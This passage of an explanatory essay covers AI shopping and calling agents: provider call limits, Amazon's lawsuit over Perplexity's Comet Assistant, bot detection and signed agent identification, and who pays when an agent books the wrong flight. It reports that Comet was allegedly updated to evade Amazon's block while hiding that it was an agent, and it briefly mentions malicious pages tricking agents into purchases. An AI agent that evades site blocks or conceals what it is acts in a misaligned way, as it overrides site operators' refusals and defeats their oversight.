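It is also hard for an agent to know when to refuse. Atlas reset one password after the tester claimed to have the account holder's approval. A daughter who manages her father's accounts might truthfully say the same, and an agent that turned her away would fail the kind of user who most needs help. A fair test would include honest requests that look suspicious and count how many the agent refuses. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

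### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement

Because an agent can't reliably tell whether users are who they claim to be, providers also limit what any user can do. Google lets Gemini call only businesses that Google has verified, blocks calls to emergency services and caps each user's daily calls. It also says it avoids calling late at night or early in the morning.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still happen |
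|---|---|---|
| Verified business numbers only | Calls to a former partner's phone | Repeated calls to the salon where she works |
| Daily cap for each user | One person calling all day | A group, or one person with many accounts |
| Limit on calls to each business | A flood of calls from many users | A few hoax bookings a week |
| User's name and a recording | Anonymous hoaxes | Hoaxes under a false name |
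| No card details or payments | Card fraud by phone | Bookings that nobody intends to keep |

The cap on calls per user is the easiest to get around. With a cap of ten calls a day, someone with 50 accounts could still call one salon 500 times in a day. A limit of five calls a day to any one business would stop nearly all of those calls, but it could also block real customers of a popular restaurant, so Google would have to set a higher limit for places that get many bookings.

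Caller ID helps too. On the Pixel 11, Gemini calls from the user's own number, which makes a hoax easier to trace and lets the business ring back about a real booking. But a business can't screen out these calls by blocking a few numbers, as it could with the designated numbers Google uses for its own calls, so it has to rely on Google to honour the opt-out.

Calls to private individuals have fewer protections, because there is no directory of people who expect strangers to phone. xAI says Grok Bot will call only individuals who have consented. The Grok assistant asks its user to approve each call, but this doesn't protect the person being called if the user is harassing them. That person would need a way to block the calls, and it should work without an X account.

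## Whether websites may refuse agents, and who answers for mistakes

A restaurant can tell Google to stop Gemini's calls. Websites have no similar arrangement with the companies whose agents visit them, and American courts are still deciding what a site can do when agents keep visiting after it has refused them. The leading case is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI search company that makes the Comet browser.

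### Amazon's case against Comet

Perplexity's Comet works like an ordinary browser but has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in the user's Amazon account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Browsers normally identify themselves to a site with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

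Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. It later alleged in its complaint that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued a few days later.

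Amazon argues that Perplexity is trespassing by going where Amazon has told it not to, even though it uses code instead of a lockpick, according to a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and said they endangered users' freedom to choose an assistant. It also says Amazon wants to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon earned $68 billion from ads last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Even if Amazon has a commercial motive, it can still have a sound objection to agents that hide what they are.

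Perplexity compares the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replies that Perplexity itself has described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," as quoted by Stockopedia, and suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter.

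### The rulings so far

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. To win, it has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law. She ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August the court threw the order out.

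The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's own browser makes every request to Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the clearest account of this process came from a brief supporting Perplexity by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the Assistant is a tool, while the law applies only to persons. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

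The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of people just for using an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute made a related point in its brief, noting that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that often depend on users voluntarily sharing access to their accounts.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

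On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that didn't match what Perplexity's own servers showed. That filing is the latest reported step as of early December 2026. Perplexity can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users for now, but it hasn't won the case.

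Contract law may give Amazon a better chance. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn's hacking claim on appeal but later lost for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement. It accepted a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages. But hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's terms itself, while Amazon is relying on conditions its customers agreed to, so it still has to show why their use of Comet makes Perplexity liable.

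Amazon may find it easier to enforce its terms against the customers. Eric Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks what the ruling means for customers, since under it they are the ones accessing the site. A criminal case against an ordinary shopper seems unlikely, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that using permitted access for an improper purpose doesn't violate the CFAA. A more realistic risk is that Amazon closes the shopper's account.

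### Muse and other sites' rules

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says it stores the details securely and that the agent can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true, and Amazon may object to Meta holding the passwords at all.

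The Comet ruling may not protect Muse. Muse runs on computers in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines, unlike Perplexity's, contact Amazon directly. Ropes & Gray advises developers that such a design could lead to a different result. OpenAI's dots also use cloud computers, and Amazon is working to block agents from OpenAI and Google too. A court could still decide that the user is the one accessing the site, wherever the browser runs. But if location matters, developers will have a legal reason to put agents on users' machines, even where the cloud would be safer or more convenient.

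Amazon also uses an agent, Buy for Me, on other companies' sites. In January 2026 some retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products in Buy for Me without asking. An Amazon spokesperson has said that apps buying on a customer's behalf should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. By that standard, Amazon should ask retailers before listing their products instead of leaving them to opt out.

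Other large sites mostly want to choose which agents they work with. eBay prohibits agents from buying for people without its approval but allows formal partnerships, according to Briefly's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents*. In 2025, Shopify added a notice to the online shops it runs for many smaller merchants, forbidding agents to complete a payment without a final review step. Etsy and Walmart agreed that autumn to sell through ChatGPT. Amazon may also partner with outside agents, since it has signalled that it is open to working with them, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*.

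### Telling an agent from a person

The simplest way for a site to keep agents out is a robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. In November 2025 Amazon added a rule for ChatGPT-User, the software ChatGPT uses to fetch live pages, according to Modern Retail (2025). But EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file isn't legally binding and a bot can ignore it.

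A site that wants to enforce its rules on agents has to look for clues that a visitor is one. An agent's request may come from a data centre instead of a home connection, or its browser may reveal that another program is controlling it. The agent may also fill in a form instantly or click without moving the pointer. None of these clues is conclusive. A person using a VPN can appear to be in a data centre, and someone who navigates by keyboard or voice may never move a pointer.

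Even an accurate detector can flag many people if agents are rare. Suppose agents make 200 of a shop's 10,000 daily visits, and the detector flags 95% of agents and 1% of people. It will flag 190 agents and 98 people, so about a third of the visitors it flags will be human. If the detector is more likely to mistake people with disabilities for agents, they will make up a larger share of those 98 than of the shop's human visitors.

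Signed identification would let honest agents prove which company runs them. The main proposal, Web Bot Auth, uses an existing standard for signing web requests. OpenAI has signed the requests of its ChatGPT agent in this way since 2025. It works as follows:

1. The provider creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs a short statement with the private key. The statement names the site and gives an expiry time. The request also says where to find the public key.
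3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If someone has altered the statement, copied it from a request to another site or kept it past its expiry, the check fails.
4. The site then applies its own policy. It might let the agent browse freely, limit how many pages it opens, require the user's approval at checkout, or refuse it.

The signature shows only that someone with the provider's key sent the request, not which customer the agent is working for or whether she approved the purchase. To establish those, the shop needs further evidence, such as the signed approvals in the Agent Payments Protocol.

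Signing is also harder for a browser like Comet, which runs on the user's machine. If Perplexity put its private key in every copy, someone would extract it and use it to impersonate the Assistant. Perplexity would have to sign each request on its servers or give every installation its own key.

Signing would let a site admit some agents without admitting every bot, and know whom to contact when an agent misbehaves. Users could also benefit, because a site that recognised an agent could skip the bot checks that now make some errands fail.

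But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so Perplexity had little reason to have its agent identify itself. A site could also show such agents higher prices. Providers will be much more willing to sign if sites promise something in return, such as access for any agent that follows published rules.

Signing could shut out people as well as bots. A student who has built her own agent probably can't negotiate with Amazon the way a large company can. If sites accept only a short list of well-known providers, new companies, people who run open-source agents and the researchers the Knight Institute wants to protect will struggle to get in. Some people with disabilities may depend on an agent that isn't on the list. It would be fairer to let anyone register a key and to exclude agents for what they do. A site would still need to limit new keys, since a spammer could register thousands.

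### A ticket for the wrong date

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to buy a flight from Boston to Denver on Friday 14 May for under $350. The airline's calendar shows two months side by side, and the agent clicks on 14 June. Ruth has already approved any purchase under her limit, so the agent buys a non-refundable $320 ticket without asking her. She notices the mistake three days later.

US rules require airlines to let customers who book directly at least a week before departure either hold a fare for 24 hours or cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. If this airline offers the refund, Ruth could have cancelled for free on the first day, and an agent that compared the confirmation email with her request straight away might have fixed the mistake without any legal argument.

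### Whether Ruth is bound

Ruth's AI agent and the airline's booking system can almost certainly form a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to act without a person reviewing each step. Both programs fit that definition, and under the act two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did.

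In their official comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool and say its user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that later programs might act autonomously, and left courts room to adapt. The Ninth Circuit has also called Comet's Assistant a tool, but only under hacking law. Treating the agent as a tool helped Perplexity there, but it would count against a user like Ruth in a contract dispute.

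The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which a United Nations body adopted in 2024 as a template for national laws, leads to the same result. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. Ruth used her agent to buy a ticket, so the purchase is hers. Someone who had asked only for a list of fares would have a better argument that the purchase was not theirs, because they did not use the agent to buy anything.

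### Whether the airline must correct it

UETA's rule for mistakes was designed for a person who types 100 instead of 10. She can cancel the order if the seller's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, but she must report it promptly and return what she received without having benefited from it. The seller can't remove this right in its terms.

Ruth has two problems with this rule. It covers an error "made by the individual", and her agent made this one. The airline also offered a chance to correct the mistake by showing a review page with the date before payment, but the agent loaded that page and carried on.

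That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. When only one side was mistaken, a US court may cancel the contract if the mistake was serious and the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Ruth would also have to show that she hadn't taken on the risk herself. A booking to Denver on 14 June is ordinary, so the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake. The UNCITRAL rule on unexpected actions sets much the same test. The airline couldn't rely on the purchase if Ruth could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

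Singapore's highest court dealt with a far more obvious error in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Two traders' accounts had automatically bought cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. Most of the judges upheld the trades because the programmer on the winning side hadn't known that the other side would be mistaken about the price. Ruth has a much weaker case, since hers involves an ordinary $320 ticket.

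A signed record limiting the purchase to 14 May could change that, because the airline's software would have had the information it needed to refuse a ticket for June.

Ruth's credit card protections probably won't help her either. Under federal rules, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, meaning use by someone who had no authority to use the card and that brought the cardholder no benefit. But Ruth authorised the agent to buy a ticket with the card. She can also dispute a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the airline delivered what the agent ordered.

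Card rules are less clear when a malicious page tricks the agent into buying something for a stranger, because the rules refer to use by a *person* other than the cardholder. A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so the cardholder made the purchase herself. She could reply that the stranger who wrote the page was the person using her card.

### Whether the provider owes her anything

If a human travel agent had booked the wrong month, Ruth could probably have made him pay, because a person who acts for someone else owes them reasonable care. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. Ruth would therefore have to claim against the company that provides the software, whose terms of service would limit what she could recover.

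OpenAI's consumer terms from 2025, for example, offer the service "as is" and cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. A user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, less than the price of Ruth's ticket. She would also have to show that the company did something wrong. Negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses, though consumer law might help if the company advertised the agent as more reliable than it was.

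Recent changes in the law give her little more. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but this doesn't create a new right to compensation. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data.

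Courts and regulators have been clearer about who is responsible for a business's own AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent much as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Ruth would have a strong claim if the airline's AI had told her agent that the ticket was for May. It is much less settled who is responsible for mistakes by a customer's own agent. The Ninth Circuit noted in August that there was little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents.

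### Who should bear the loss

Existing law leaves the $320 loss with Ruth. Lawmakers could move it to the seller or the provider, or spread it across all users.

| Who pays | Behaviour it encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Giving clear instructions and checking bookings | The provider has little financial reason to prevent errors |
| The seller | Clear calendars and easy cancellation | Customers who change their minds can blame an agent |
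| The provider | Better checks before and after buying | Higher fees, more prompts and refusal of risky errands |
| A fund or insurer, paid for by all users | Quick refunds without arguing over fault | Everyone takes less care unless premiums reflect error rates |

Suppose one purchase in 200 goes wrong and can't be reversed, at an average loss of $200. Errors then cost an average of $1 per purchase. If a second check costs 10 cents per purchase and would prevent half of these errors, it saves 50 cents. A provider that pays for errors will add the check, but otherwise its only reason to do so is to protect its reputation.

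The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that nobody should be held to a lower standard of care because they use an AI in place of a person. Under that rule, Ruth's provider would owe her roughly the same care over her ticket as a human travel agent would. But if providers had to pay for every error, they might stop offering agents for free, or ask users to confirm so often that the agents saved little time.

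Sellers can more easily fix an error early than pay for it late. An airline that learns of a mistaken booking within a day can usually resell the seat, but a month later it may not be able to. This is a reason to give customers a short period in which to cancel. If the period applies to every customer, whether or not she used an agent, the airline doesn't have to work out whose story is true.

After that period, who bears the loss should depend on what caused the mistake. Ruth gave the right date and the airline's calendar was clear, so her provider should pay. If she had written only "the 14th", she should bear at least part of the loss, though a careful agent would have asked which month she meant. If the calendar had jumped from May to June after the agent made its choice, the airline should pay.

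Settling this requires a record of what Ruth asked for, what the page showed and what the agent clicked. The provider usually holds that record and would benefit from leaving parts out, so Ruth should get a copy automatically with her receipt. Neither side will want to pay a lawyer to reconstruct the record over a $320 ticket, so the provider should have to refund her if it can't produce one.
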